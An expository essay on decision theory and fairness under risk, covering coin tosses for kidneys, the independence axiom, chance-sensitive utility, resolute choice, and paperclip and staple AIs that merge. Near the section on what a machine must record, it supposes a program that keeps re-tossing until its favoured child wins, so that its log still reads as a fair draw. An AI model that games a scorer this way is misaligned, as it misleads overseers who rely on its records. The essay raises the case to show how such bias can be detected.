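The same conflict arises for a person who has a stake in the result. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, consider someone who chooses between amounts of money for themselves and one other person. Suppose the chooser slightly prefers (8, 5) to (7, 7), where their own amount comes first. Now suppose they must choose before a coin toss. Tails gives the split they picked, and heads gives (1000, 0) either way. Because heads is so bad for the other person, a chooser who cares about that person's chances may now pick (7, 7).

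Independence rules out this change of mind. Both options have the same result on heads, so heads drops out of the comparison, just as the third person's score dropped out when we compared two splits between Ann and Ben by summing square roots. Fairness of chances depends on letting what would have happened on heads affect a choice about tails, which a rule that averages across states can't do.

Suppose a chooser scores each outcome by adding the square roots of the two parties' amounts. When the outcomes are certain, (12, 4) scores 5.46 and (7, 7) scores 5.29, so the chooser picks (12, 4). Now suppose a fair coin toss decides between the option they pick and (1000, 0). If they average the scores over the toss, they still pick (12, 4). If they take expectations first, (12, 4) gives expected amounts of (506, 2), which score 23.91, and (7, 7) gives (503.5, 3.5), which score 24.31, so they pick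 (7, 7). Fudenberg and Levine observe that without lotteries it is hard to tell whether such a person cares about fairness or is merely altruistic.

They examine five well-known models of social preference, which economists designed for certain outcomes. The model of Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, for example, gives the chooser a utility of

U(m, y) = m − α max(y − m, 0) − β max(m − y, 0)

where m is the chooser's money, y is the other person's, α measures dislike of being behind and β measures dislike of being ahead. If economists extend any of the five to lotteries by averaging utility, independence holds and the concern for chances disappears. Applying the formula to expected money brings the concern back, but removes something else.

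It removes a concern for whether people end up equal. Many people might prefer a coin toss in which both sides win or both lose to one in which exactly one side wins. Fudenberg and Levine prove that nobody with consistent preferences can have this preference and also rank gambles over their own money regardless of how their results correlate with the other person's. Suppose you get 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and I would rather win on heads too, so that our results match. If I ignore how our results correlate, I must still prefer to win on heads when you win on tails. But then I prefer opposite results to matching ones, which contradicts my original preference, since the names of the sides shouldn't matter.

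### Three lotteries and four rules

A lottery can therefore give people equal chances without giving them equal results. Suppose the hospital can give a kidney to Ann, toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben gets it, or accept two kidneys from a donor that are either both usable or both unusable, with even odds. In the third option, the shared fate, each patient has the same chance as under the toss, but either both get a usable kidney or neither does. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, describes the same structure and reports the intuition that the toss is better than the gift to Ann and the shared fate is better than the toss. The expected number of successful transplants is 1 in all three options, so they are equal under Harsanyi's sum.

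| Rule | Kidney to Ann | Coin toss | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of square roots | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots of expectations | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of expectations | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even mixture of the two minimum rules | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The rules that use expectations rank the toss above the gift because the toss equalises the patients' chances. They rank the toss and the shared fate equally because both give each patient an expectation of 0.5. The expected minimum ranks the shared fate highest, because it is the only option in which the worse-off patient can get a kidney, but it ranks the toss no higher than the gift. Only the mixture reproduces the whole intuitive ranking. Engineers who train a learning agent on a welfare function must likewise choose between scoring each run and scoring the average over runs.

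The expected sum of square roots makes neither distinction, although it gives priority to the worse off. Each patient contributes 1 in a state where they get a kidney and 0 in a state where they don't, and these contributions are added together. The expected total is the same whether or not Ann and Ben get kidneys in the same state. Broome's example from the 2015 symposium has a similar pair of options, G with a shared fate and H with opposite fates. He argues that an egalitarian must rank G above H, whereas a prioritarian must rank them equally.

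The prioritarian half of that argument depends on averaging the sum of square roots itself. Fleurbaey instead defends converting each result into its equally distributed equivalent before averaging. Under the square-root rule, the equivalent of (1, 0) is 0.25, since two square roots of 0.25 add up to 1. The gift and the toss therefore both score 0.25. The shared fate has an equivalent of 1 or 0, so it scores 0.5. The sum of square roots and its equally distributed equivalent rank all results that are certain identically, but they rank lotteries differently. Specifying only how an objective ranks results that are certain therefore doesn't settle how it treats risk.

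An objective that makes both intuitive comparisons has to give up two principles. Ranking the toss above the gift violates state dominance, as Diamond's objection shows. Ranking the shared fate above the toss violates ex ante Pareto, because each patient has an even chance of a kidney either way and so has no reason of their own to prefer one to the other.

Ex ante Pareto is easier to give up when people disagree about the facts. Mongin and Pivato describe a gamble in which one person gains 20 and the other loses 10 in one state, and the reverse happens in the other state. Each person thinks their own winning state has a probability of 0.6, so each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Ex ante Pareto requires the observer to approve the gamble, but both people favor it only because their beliefs are incompatible, and one of them will certainly lose 10. The kidney cases are harder for a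 critic of the principle because both patients know and agree on the odds.

### Quadratic welfare

Society can also favour the toss without applying a concave function to expectations. In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) keep Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals and a strong form of ex ante Pareto, but replace independence at the social level with two other requirements. The first is a preference for randomisation. If society ranks two options equally while some people prefer one and some the other, tossing a fair coin between them must be better than either. The second is mixture symmetry. If society ranks two options equally, a lottery that gives them probabilities of ⅓ and ⅔ must be as good as one that gives them ⅔ and ⅓. Epstein and Segal argue that preferring one of these lotteries would show a bias towards the people it favours, which contradicts the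 judgement that the two options are equally good.

Together with a continuity condition, these requirements hold exactly when welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that rises with each of them and values even mixtures in the way just described. It can contain the expected utilities themselves, their squares and their products in pairs, but nothing more complicated. A simple example for two people is

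W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂

If Ann gets the kidney with probability p and Ben gets it otherwise, the score is 1 + p(1 − p). Giving the kidney to one of them outright scores 1, a coin weighted 70 to 30 scores 1.21, and a fair coin scores 1.25, the maximum.

Mixture symmetry is more restrictive when the two options aren't mirror images. The function above gives both (3, 0) and (1, 1) a score of 3. A lottery between them has expectations of (2.5, 0.25) if the probability of (3, 0) is ¾, and (1.5, 0.75) if it is ¼. Both lotteries score 3.375, as mixture symmetry requires. The sum of square roots of expectations violates mixture symmetry. It gives both (4, 0) and (1, 1) a score of 2, but a lottery between them scores 2.30 if the probability of (4, 0) is ¾ and 2.19 if it is ¼.

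A quadratic function of this kind takes only expected utilities as inputs, so it also scores the shared fate at 1.25. Epstein and Segal's product term makes the value of raising one person's expected utility depend on the other's, but it does not depend on whether the two people win or lose together.

### Combining the two kinds of equality

An objective can register both kinds of equality if it contains a term for each. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, imagines two brothers and a single ticket to the Super Bowl. Tossing a coin gives them equal chances, but the loser will still envy the winner. Saito represents the preferences of somebody in this position by

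V = δ × U(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × expected U(payoffs)

where U is Fehr and Schmidt's formula and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal chances. Fudenberg and Levine propose the same kind of mixture. With one unit at stake, it puts the shared fate ahead of the toss by ½(1 − δ)(α + β), so any positive weight on results is enough to separate them as long as the chooser minds inequality.

Saito derives the formula from axioms. Under the most important one, a lottery is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good in both the equality-adjusted value of people's expectations and the expected equality-adjusted value of their results. The shared fate and the toss are a simple case, because they match on expectations and differ only in results.

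The formula also fits some choices people make in experiments. In one experiment Saito cites, Philipp Kircher and colleagues let 60 people keep one euro, donate it to the Red Cross or randomise evenly between the two. A quarter randomised. In a two-person version of Saito's model, with α = 1 and β = 0.8, a person who can choose any probability of keeping a prize chooses ½ if δ is at least ⅔ and otherwise keeps the prize. The experiment shows that some people are willing to give up a sure gain for a coin toss, but not that they are right to do so.

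The weight matters when the two kinds of equality favour different options. In an example that Mongin and Pivato report, Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico compare a steady option that always gives two people (3, 1) with a gamble that gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at even odds. The gamble equalises their expectations at 2 each but guarantees a larger gap afterwards. The minimum of expectations is 1 for the steady option and 2 for the gamble, while the expected minimum is 1 for the steady option and 0 for the gamble. An even mixture of these rules scores both options at 1, so any change in the weight breaks the tie.

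A mixture may also choose an option that everyone expects to be worse for them. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of (9, 81) or (81, 9), and another gives even odds of (25, 64) or (64, 25). Both people expect 45 from the first gamble and 44.5 from the second. The even mixture of the two minimum rules scores the first at (9 + 45)/2 = 27 and the second at (25 + 44.5)/2 = 34.75, so it chooses the second. A designer may think that so much less inequality justifies the loss of half a point each, but both people would have chosen the first gamble in advance.

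A weighted average isn't the only possible compromise. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed an objective that gives a weight to every combination of person and state, calculates the weighted average under several such sets of weights, and keeps the lowest. Mongin and Pivato illustrate it with four sets of weights:

| Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Ben, heads | Ben, tails | Kidney to Ann | Coin toss | Shared fate |
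|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| | | | Lowest score | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The gift scores badly because two of the sets give most of the weight to Ben. The toss scores better but still does less well under at least one set, while the shared fate scores 0.5 under every set. These scores give the intuitive ranking without separate terms for chances and results, though it is less clear what the individual weights mean or how to choose them.

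### Whether chances can be unfair

These compromises are worth making only if equal chances matter in themselves. Harsanyi argued in 1975 that they don't, because Diamond's options come after an earlier lottery, in which chance settled who would be Ann and who would be Ben. He thought an observer who takes this "great lottery of life" into account has no reason to add another. According to Mongin and Pivato, Simon Grant and colleagues have replied that a lottery over who one will be needn't follow the same axioms as a lottery over what will happen.

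Fleurbaey gives a more detailed argument, which starts with a device that contains the name of the patient who will get the kidney. If the name is Ann's, using the device is the same as giving her the kidney, and if it is Ben's, an impartial observer should think the result equally good. Fleurbaey argues that hiding the name shouldn't change this evaluation, since it was the same for either name. A coin toss is also deterministic, because the coin's starting position and speed already determine who wins. In his view, the toss only creates the illusion that both patients can win. He thinks a truly random device would make no practical difference either, because it would still be certain that exactly one patient loses.

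A defender of the toss can reject the argument at the step where the name is hidden. That step infers that the hidden-name device is no better than the gift because it is no better under either name. The inference relies on state dominance, the principle that Diamond's objection calls into question. Fleurbaey supports the principle with the idea that an evaluator should imitate someone who knows everything. Such an evaluator would know who will win, and so would never face a choice between a lottery and a certainty. The two sides disagree about whether the hospital should imitate someone in that position.

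His argument does raise doubt about why we have the original intuition. We may dislike giving the kidney straight to Ann because we suspect that somebody chose her for a bad reason, such as her being the niece of the king's butler. Fleurbaey suggests adding to the case that an earlier coin toss selected her. Giving her the kidney directly then seems about as good as tossing a new coin, which suggests that the intuition is at least partly about impartial selection.

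In *Against Fair Chances*, Nir Eyal argues more generally against Diamond, Broome and others who hold that a distribution of risks can itself be fair or unfair. He asks, for example, whether a gap of a given size between the richest and the poorest is more unfair if a racial minority, or the least educated, make up a disproportionate share of the poor. Anyone who answers yes may be counting group members' higher risk of poverty as an unfairness in addition to the poverty itself.

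This disagreement affects decisions about public safety. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people are much more willing to rescue an identified person in great danger than to prevent a larger number of deaths among people who can't yet be identified. Suppose a trapped miner has a 50 per cent chance of dying, and 1,000 other people each have a 0.1 per cent chance. The same money could cut the miner's risk to 10 per cent, saving 0.4 lives on average, or halve everyone else's, saving 0.5. An objective of minimising expected deaths favours prevention, while one that gives priority to the person with the worst prospects favours the rescue. Fleurbaey regards this as mainly another case of the conflict between judging people's chances beforehand and judging the results afterwards.

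Equal results are not always attractive either. Suppose two people face either one certain death or a shared fate in which both die or both survive, at even odds. The expected number of deaths is 1 in each case, and the shared fate leaves no inequality. Fleurbaey, drawing on the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, notes that many people would still rather accept one certain death than risk losing both people. Keeney also considered risk equity, the preference for spreading a given total risk more evenly, which favours giving each person an independent 50 per cent risk over one certain death. Moving from one certain death to independent risks takes half the probability away from one death and adds a quarter each to no deaths and two deaths. Moving from independent risks to the shared fate makes the same change again. If an objective scores each number of deaths and averages the scores, it must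 therefore count both changes as improvements or neither. It can't favour spreading the risk and also prefer one certain death to the shared fate.

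## Writing the procedure into the outcome

Diamond's objection works only if receiving a kidney through a fair toss is the same outcome as receiving one without a toss. The most common defence of expected utility theory is that these are different outcomes. If it matters how someone receives a good, the defender includes that in the description of the outcome and gives a higher score to outcomes reached by a fair draw.

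*VNM expected utility theory*, a forum post about von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, considers a parent with one car to give to a son or a daughter. The parent thinks it equally good for either child to get the car, but would rather toss a coin than pick. If "the son gets the car" and "the daughter gets the car" are the only outcomes, the independence axiom forbids this preference, because an even mixture of two equally good outcomes has to be exactly as good as either. But suppose the parent splits each outcome in two:

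| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Son gets the car after a coin toss | 10.1 |
| Daughter gets the car after a coin toss | 10.1 |
| Son gets the car after an arbitrary choice | 10 |
| Daughter gets the car after an arbitrary choice | 10 |

The toss now scores ½ × 10.1 + ½ × 10.1 = 10.1, and picking a child scores 10. Preferring the toss no longer violates independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the outcomes that picking would produce. State dominance requires preferring the toss, since it gives a better result whether the coin lands heads or tails.

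The scores also determine how much risk the parent would accept for the sake of fairness. If nobody getting the car counts as 0, the parent would accept a risk of just under 1 per cent of losing the car altogether to be able to toss for it, because 10 ÷ 10.1 is about 0.9901.

Harsanyi's plain sum can accommodate the toss in the same way, again by Broome's dispersion. In the kidney case, suppose the patient who goes without scores 0 after a fair toss but −0.1 if the doctors simply picked the other patient. The total is then 1 with the toss and 0.9 without it.

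### Options that cannot exist

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives the scores from preferences among all lotteries over the outcomes, whatever the probabilities, and not just among the options that the parent might really face. A score of 10 for picking the son, for instance, means that the parent is indifferent between picking him and a lottery with a 99.01 per cent chance of "the son gets the car after a fair toss" and a 0.99 per cent chance of no car. But this lottery gives the daughter no chance of the car, so the son can't have won it in a fair toss.

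The extreme case is an option that leads to "the son gets the car after a fair toss" with certainty. Its score under the theory is 10.1, the same as a real toss. The description could be read as news that the coin has already landed in the son's favour, but before the toss, no option can be both fair to the daughter and certain to go against her. A parent can have preferences about things that merely don't exist, such as flying cars, but this option seems to contradict itself.

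The parent could recover the same scores from options that make sense by keeping the children's chances equal at about 49.5 per cent each. But the theorem also assumes the lotteries that don't make sense, so it no longer guarantees that a parent with sensible preferences has such a utility function.

A related difficulty concerns the source of the chances. The theorem treats two options as identical if they lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and *VNM expected utility theory* points out that its proof assumes a source of randomness that doesn't itself matter to the agent. Suppose the parent uses a spinner that lands on "pick the son" or "pick the daughter" with equal probability. If the spinner counts as an even lottery over arbitrary choices, it scores 10, even though it gives each child the same chance as the coin. If the parent decides that the spinner is as fair as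 the coin, its results count as fair choices too, and it scores 10.1. But then it's hard to say what an even lottery over arbitrary choices would be, since any device that produced even odds would also make the choice fair.

Another reading in the post keeps the plain outcomes and treats the toss as a tie-breaker. Scoring the toss and the gifts equally then means only that the parent wouldn't give up any chance of a car for the sake of tossing. The parent may still toss when doing so doesn't reduce that chance, but would refuse a lottery that gives each child a 49 per cent chance of the car and leaves a 2 per cent chance that neither gets it. This reading avoids the odd lotteries by leaving fairness out of the objective, so a machine that maximised the objective could skip the toss every time.

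### The charge of emptiness

Redescription can also represent any other pattern of choice. If we label each outcome with the set of options it came from, we can score whatever an agent chose at 1 and everything else at 0. A parent who tosses a coin for cars but always gives bicycles to the son maximises a function built this way, and so does a parent who does the reverse. If there is no limit on how finely we may describe outcomes, an objective over worlds can represent fairness only because it can represent any way of choosing, fair or unfair.

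Decision theorists noticed this early. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that after such a move zero is no longer the same as zero, and Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that without constraints on how to interpret outcomes, the theory becomes empty both as a description of choice and as a guide to it. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, criticises attempts to protect even transitivity in this way. Transitivity is the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

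Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if the alternative is mountaineering but not if it is Rome, so "home" is really two outcomes. Once he separates them, his preferences are no longer circular. If we accept every explanation of this kind, transitivity never rules out any preferences.

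Broome replies by limiting redescription. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A car won in a fair toss therefore differs from a car handed over on a whim, provided that the unfairness of the second is a reason to prefer the first. A toss on Tuesday and a toss on Wednesday count as the same outcome. The test also rules out the function that scores every actual choice at 1, because the labels it uses usually give nobody a reason to prefer one outcome to another.

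This gives the theory some content again, but the content comes from ethics rather than the axioms. Anyone who agrees with Fleurbaey that a toss merely creates the illusion that both people can win has no grounds for splitting the outcomes, so for them the axioms still forbid preferring the toss. Expected utility theory therefore can't settle whether a fair lottery is better than a gift, because we have to answer that question before we can apply the theory.

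Baccelli and Mongin have other doubts about Broome's principle. They say "rational" could mean either that a preference fits the agent's other preferences or that it is justified in some deeper sense. They also endorse the philosopher James Dreier's objection that a reason somebody could have for a preference need not be the reason they do have. A parent who tosses a coin because deciding is tedious may not care about fairness. On a rival principle, two outcomes differ only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this principle is better and keep Broome's as a fallback for easy cases, but they warn that it can be hard to find out which distinctions an agent draws.

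A redescription can also be incomplete. The economist Maurice Allais devised a choice between a sure 100 million francs and a gamble that probably pays 100 million, may pay 500 million and has a small chance of paying nothing. Defenders of expected utility often relabel the losing result as "nothing, with regret". Baccelli and Mongin point out that someone who takes the sure 100 million should also feel regret on learning that the gamble would have paid 500 million, and that the usual relabelling omits this regret.

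The car example has a similar gap, because it has no entry for a biased coin. A complete description would need a score for every probability p that the son gets the car. One candidate is

10 + 0.4p(1 − p)

which gives 10.1 for a fair coin, 10.084 for a coin weighted 70 to 30, 10.036 for one weighted 90 to 10, and 10 for simply picking a child. Apart from the choice of units, this is the quadratic formula that Epstein and Segal's conditions allow for the kidney. As a ranking of lotteries over plain results, it violates independence. As an average of scores for outcomes that include the odds, it satisfies expected utility theory. The two versions rank every draw identically.

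In a response to Baccelli and Mongin, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he would rather keep the simple averaging rule and put constraints on the utility function. He accepts that defining utility over material goods alone and changing the rule instead may be more convenient for some purposes. He thinks it unfortunate that both projects are called expected utility theory.

### Scoring chances directly

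*How Valuable are Chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2015) develops the finer description into a general theory, now known as chance-sensitive utility, which scores a plain result together with the objective probabilities that led to it. They motivate the theory with the example of a father who has a watch to give away. His son Bob doesn't want the watch, but is outraged when the father announces that Bob's sibling will get it. The father tosses a coin instead, and Bob is satisfied. The chance can't matter to Bob as a means of getting the watch, because he doesn't want it. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that having the chance is part of being treated fairly, rather than a means to it.

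Their theory builds on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which scores propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. For a draw that produces result Aᵢ with known chance αᵢ, this gives

V(draw) = Σ V(Aᵢ and draw) × P(Aᵢ given draw)

Two further principles turn this into ordinary expected utility. The Principal Principle, from the philosopher David Lewis, requires the agent's degree of belief in a result to match its known chance, so P(Aᵢ given draw) becomes αᵢ. Chance Neutrality holds that once we know what happened, it no longer matters how likely it was, so V(Aᵢ and draw) becomes V(Aᵢ). Together they yield

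V(draw) = Σ V(Aᵢ) × αᵢ

which Stefánsson and Bradley call Linearity. Under Linearity, tossing for the car is no better than simply picking a child.

Stefánsson and Bradley keep the Principal Principle but give up Chance Neutrality, and with it Linearity. The toss can then score 10.1, because "the son gets the car, at even odds" may be worth more than "the son gets the car, with certainty".

Stefánsson and Bradley first challenge Linearity with a case of two cancer patients, where treating both seems exactly twice as good as treating one. Linearity then implies indifference between treating one patient for certain and an even chance of treating both or neither, which many people would reject. But they concede that a defender could deny that we can measure moral value without first consulting our attitudes to risk. Their main argument, which doesn't assume that we can, uses a theorem about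 money by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the last, and that she turns down an even gamble between losing $100 and winning $125 whenever her wealth is below $300,000. Linearity then implies that at $290,000 she must also turn down an even gamble between losing $600 and winning $36 billion. Many people would refuse the first gamble but hardly anyone would refuse the second, and Stefánsson and Bradley see nothing irrational in that combination.

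They stress that these arguments don't by themselves count against independence, since someone can value chances for their own sake and still satisfy it. The parent with the car can't satisfy independence, at least for lotteries over plain results. Chance-sensitive utility still averages scores, but the scores are for full descriptions that include the chances.

This framework also avoids the contradictory lotteries. "The son won a fair toss" is coherent as news, even though nobody can choose it in advance, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't require preferences over every mixture of outcomes. However, an agent's preferences no longer determine its utilities and probabilities as tightly. *VNM expected utility theory* recommends the mathematician Ethan Bolker's axioms for this kind of theory despite that drawback.

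It is less clear whether Stefánsson and Bradley's theory escapes the charge of emptiness. They object that writing "no watch, but fair treatment" into an outcome saves Chance Neutrality only in form, because "fair treatment" already contains the chance. They describe their own theory as a principled version of Broome's strategy because it adds only objective probabilities to outcomes. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, likewise read Bradley's later book as endorsing and extending the strategy of redefinition. This restriction does prevent outcomes from being redefined to include the day of the week or the menu of options. But a parent who thinks a coin weighted 90 to 10 towards the son is ideal also has a chance-sensitive utility function, so the theory can represent a concern with fair chances but does not specify which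 chances are fair.

In *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, Stefánsson (2015) extends Jeffrey's theory to counterfactual prospects, meaning what would have happened had things gone differently. He argues that the extended theory captures common intuitions about fair chances better than classical decision theory does.

### What a machine has to record

Suppose one program decides which child gets the car, and a second program scores the decision. The final state shows only which child got the car, so the second program needs a record of the procedure, including the odds, to award the extra 0.1 for a fair toss.

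The odds also have to be recorded as of a particular time because, as Stefánsson and Bradley note, on most theories of chance the probability of an event becomes 1 once it has happened. A log that gives the son's chance after the coin has landed will therefore show 1 whether he won a fair toss or received a gift. The right source for the earlier figure depends on what chances are. If they are just frequencies, a long enough record of the coin's results contains them, but if two worlds can share every event and still differ in their chances, no record of results is enough. For a single draw, the designer has to supply the odds in either case, perhaps by inspecting the random number generator.

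Even a log with accurate odds can fail to show unfairness. Suppose the program has a slight reason to favour the son, so that a fair toss scores 10.15 if he wins and 10.1 if his sister wins. Tossing once is then worth 10.125 on average. The program can guarantee 10.15 by tossing again whenever the daughter wins and stopping as soon as the son does, which produces the contradictory option of a fair toss that the son is certain to win. Each toss is fair and the last entry in the log reads "son won at even odds", but the daughter never had a chance.

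Logging every toss would expose the trick if the daughter won the first one. If the son won it, the log would match an honest program's. The two programs differ only in what they would have done had the coin landed the other way, and no log of events contains that, however much memory an engineer adds to the agent's state. To detect the difference, the scorer has to examine the program's decision rule or rerun the program with the first toss reversed.

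## Keeping to a fair plan after the coin has landed

The program that keeps tossing until the son wins is biased, but an agent with no favourite can also keep tossing. Suppose a hospital ranks its options by the sum of the square roots of the patients' expected utilities. Tossing a coin for the kidney scores 1.41 and giving it directly to either patient scores 1, so the hospital tosses, and Ann wins. Giving her the kidney now scores 1, because Ben no longer has any chance of it, while a second toss scores 1.41. The same comparison favours another toss after every result, so neither patient ever gets the kidney.

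A penalty for each toss doesn't reliably prevent repeated tossing. If every toss delayed the operation and destroyed a tenth of the kidney's remaining benefit, one more toss would still score about a third more than handing the kidney over. After ten tosses, only 35 per cent of the benefit would remain.

As Fleurbaey recounts, the economist Peter Hammond used this problem to defend expected utility against Diamond. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post in favour of dropping the independence axiom, treats a 1988 result of Hammond's as the best argument for keeping it. The result concerns agents that meet two conditions. A dynamically consistent agent carries out the plan it made before it knew how chance would turn out. A forward-looking agent chooses at each point only on the basis of what can still happen. (Decision theorists call this consequentialism, but it isn't the ethical doctrine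 of that name.)

Suppose an agent prefers B to A when those are the only options, but prefers A as the fallback in case a coin toss fails to deliver C. It plans on A. If the toss fails, C is no longer possible, so a forward-looking agent chooses between A and B alone, takes B and breaks its plan. An agent that is forward-looking and keeps to its plans therefore can't let C affect how it ranks A and B, as the independence axiom requires. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, make explicit that this argument also assumes reduction, which means that the agent values a plan exactly as it values a single lottery with the same results.

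### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina gave up the forward-looking condition instead. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues retell his story in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2020). A mother has two children and one treat that she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin than choose, so she tosses, and her daughter wins. Her son then points out that, by her own preferences, she should toss again. She replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance." For Machina, a risk that somebody has borne is gone only in the sense that eaten food is gone. The person still bore it, and that can still affect what the mother should do next.

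The son's proposal is unfair when judged by each child's overall chances. As Bradley and Stefánsson observe, if the mother tosses again only when her daughter wins, her son has a three-quarters chance of the treat from the start and her daughter only a quarter. The mother could avoid this bias by tossing a second time whoever wins the first toss, but that would be pointless, because one toss already gives each child a chance of a half.

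Keeping to the plan is harder when breaking it would do more good. Bradley and Stefánsson describe such a case, adapted here to the kidney. The hospital can give the kidney to Ann, who would get a benefit of 1, or toss a coin between Ben and a third patient, Carla, either of whom would get 0.95. The toss scores higher under the square-root rule, 1.38 to 1. But once Ben has won, giving the kidney to Ann instead would produce slightly more benefit, and a forward-looking hospital would do so. If it foresaw this, it would skip the toss and give the kidney to Ann, so it could never use a coin to be fair.

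Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, since people use coins fairly all the time. If a chance is worth having for its own sake, the toss benefited both Ben and Carla, and the hospital would destroy that benefit by ignoring the result. It can therefore foresee that honouring the toss will still be best after the coin lands. This requires the hospital to take past events into account when it chooses, unless it includes the chances it gave people in the description of the outcome, as in the previous section. Another explanation, from the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen, is that the winner of the toss now has a right to the good.

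The same attitude can make an agent avoid information. A hospital that wants to use a coin fairly has to decide who gets heads before it learns how the coin landed. Some decision theorists see avoiding free information as a sign of irrationality. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that we should expect this behavior from anyone who cares about chances, so it can't show that caring about them is a mistake.

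### A couple with a fallback

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, describes a married couple who violate independence for the sake of fairness. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far better than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They will move to California if he gets the offer. Otherwise they plan to move to Atlanta, because the chance of California already benefits Bob so much.

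Garrabrant calls the rule behind this plan geometric rationality. It works out each party's expected utility and ranks options by the geometric mean of these expectations, which is Nash welfare applied before chance is resolved. The parties can also have different weights. Garrabrant gives no utilities for the couple, but the following ones fit the story:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
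| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta when choosing between the two cities, but they prefer Atlanta as the fallback to California. Both plans give the same 80 per cent chance of California, so independence requires the couple to rank the fallbacks in the same order as the cities.

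A trader might try to exploit them so that they lose money whether or not the job offer comes. They start with Boston as their fallback and pay a penny to change it to Atlanta. If the offer doesn't come, the trader offers to change the destination back to Boston for another penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they accept, and have paid twice to end up with their original plan. If the offer does come, they have paid a penny for a change that made no difference.

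Garrabrant answers that the couple will refuse the second trade, because Bob did very well in the possible worlds where the offer came, and Atlanta is Alice's share of the same bargain. Decision theorists who work on AI call an agent updateless if it acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. *On The Independence Axiom* connects this idea to the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best plan for the whole tree of possibilities and then follows it. The post points out that, given Hammond's result, independence is one way to avoid such traders, but not the only way. A resolute agent also avoids them, because they make their money when somebody changes plan halfway.

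A more modest way to avoid the trader is to be what decision theorists call sophisticated, which means predicting what you will want later and making only plans that you will keep. A sophisticated couple would know that they would choose Boston once California was out of the question, so they wouldn't pay to change the fallback. They would be safe from the trader, but would have to settle for a plan that scores 17.2 when one that scores 18.04 was available. Being resolute is better by their own standard if they can manage it, but a couple who intend to be resolute and then give in are still vulnerable to the trader.

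One objection is that Bob could compensate Alice. If they can transfer utility one for one and the offer doesn't come, they could move to Boston and Bob could give Alice 1.5 units, leaving her with 3.5 and him with 1.5. Both would be better off than in Atlanta, so insisting on Atlanta would be wasteful. Garrabrant accepts that a couple who can make such transfers should maximise the sum of their utilities and then settle up. He chose the example of where to spend the rest of their lives because that is hard to compensate somebody for. The objection therefore limits the case to goods that money or favours can't replace, and a kidney is plausibly one of them.

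Another objection is that the couple need no new theory of rationality, only a utility function that depends on the facts. It could score the cities by Bob's preferences if he gets the offer and by Alice's if he doesn't. By maximising its expected value, the couple would move to California or Atlanta, as planned, without violating independence. But this function doesn't include the odds, and the couple's plan depends on them. With the utilities in the table, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of an offer is above one third. If the chance was 5 per cent, Bob gained very little from the possibility of California, and the couple should fall back on Boston. To cover both cases, a single function would have to score the same move after the same rejection differently, depending on how likely the offer had been.

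### Two AIs that want to merge

The same difficulty arises when the parties are AI systems. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, imagines an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each. Each might therefore do better by handing its resources to a single new AI.

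Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI consider merging into one AI that maximises the sum of their utilities. If the merged AI could reach the paperclip goal with a probability of 0.90 and the staple goal with a probability of 0.91, it would make staples every time, so the paperclip AI would refuse to merge. Giving paperclips slightly more weight could produce an exact tie, but the merged AI would then be indifferent between making paperclips, making staples and tossing a coin. No choice of weights can make the toss strictly better than both of the other options. Maximising the product of the two expected utilities does make the toss better, because the product is 0.45 × 0.455 for a fair toss and zero if one side has no chance. Wei Dai concluded that even AIs that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility might agree to build one that violates them.

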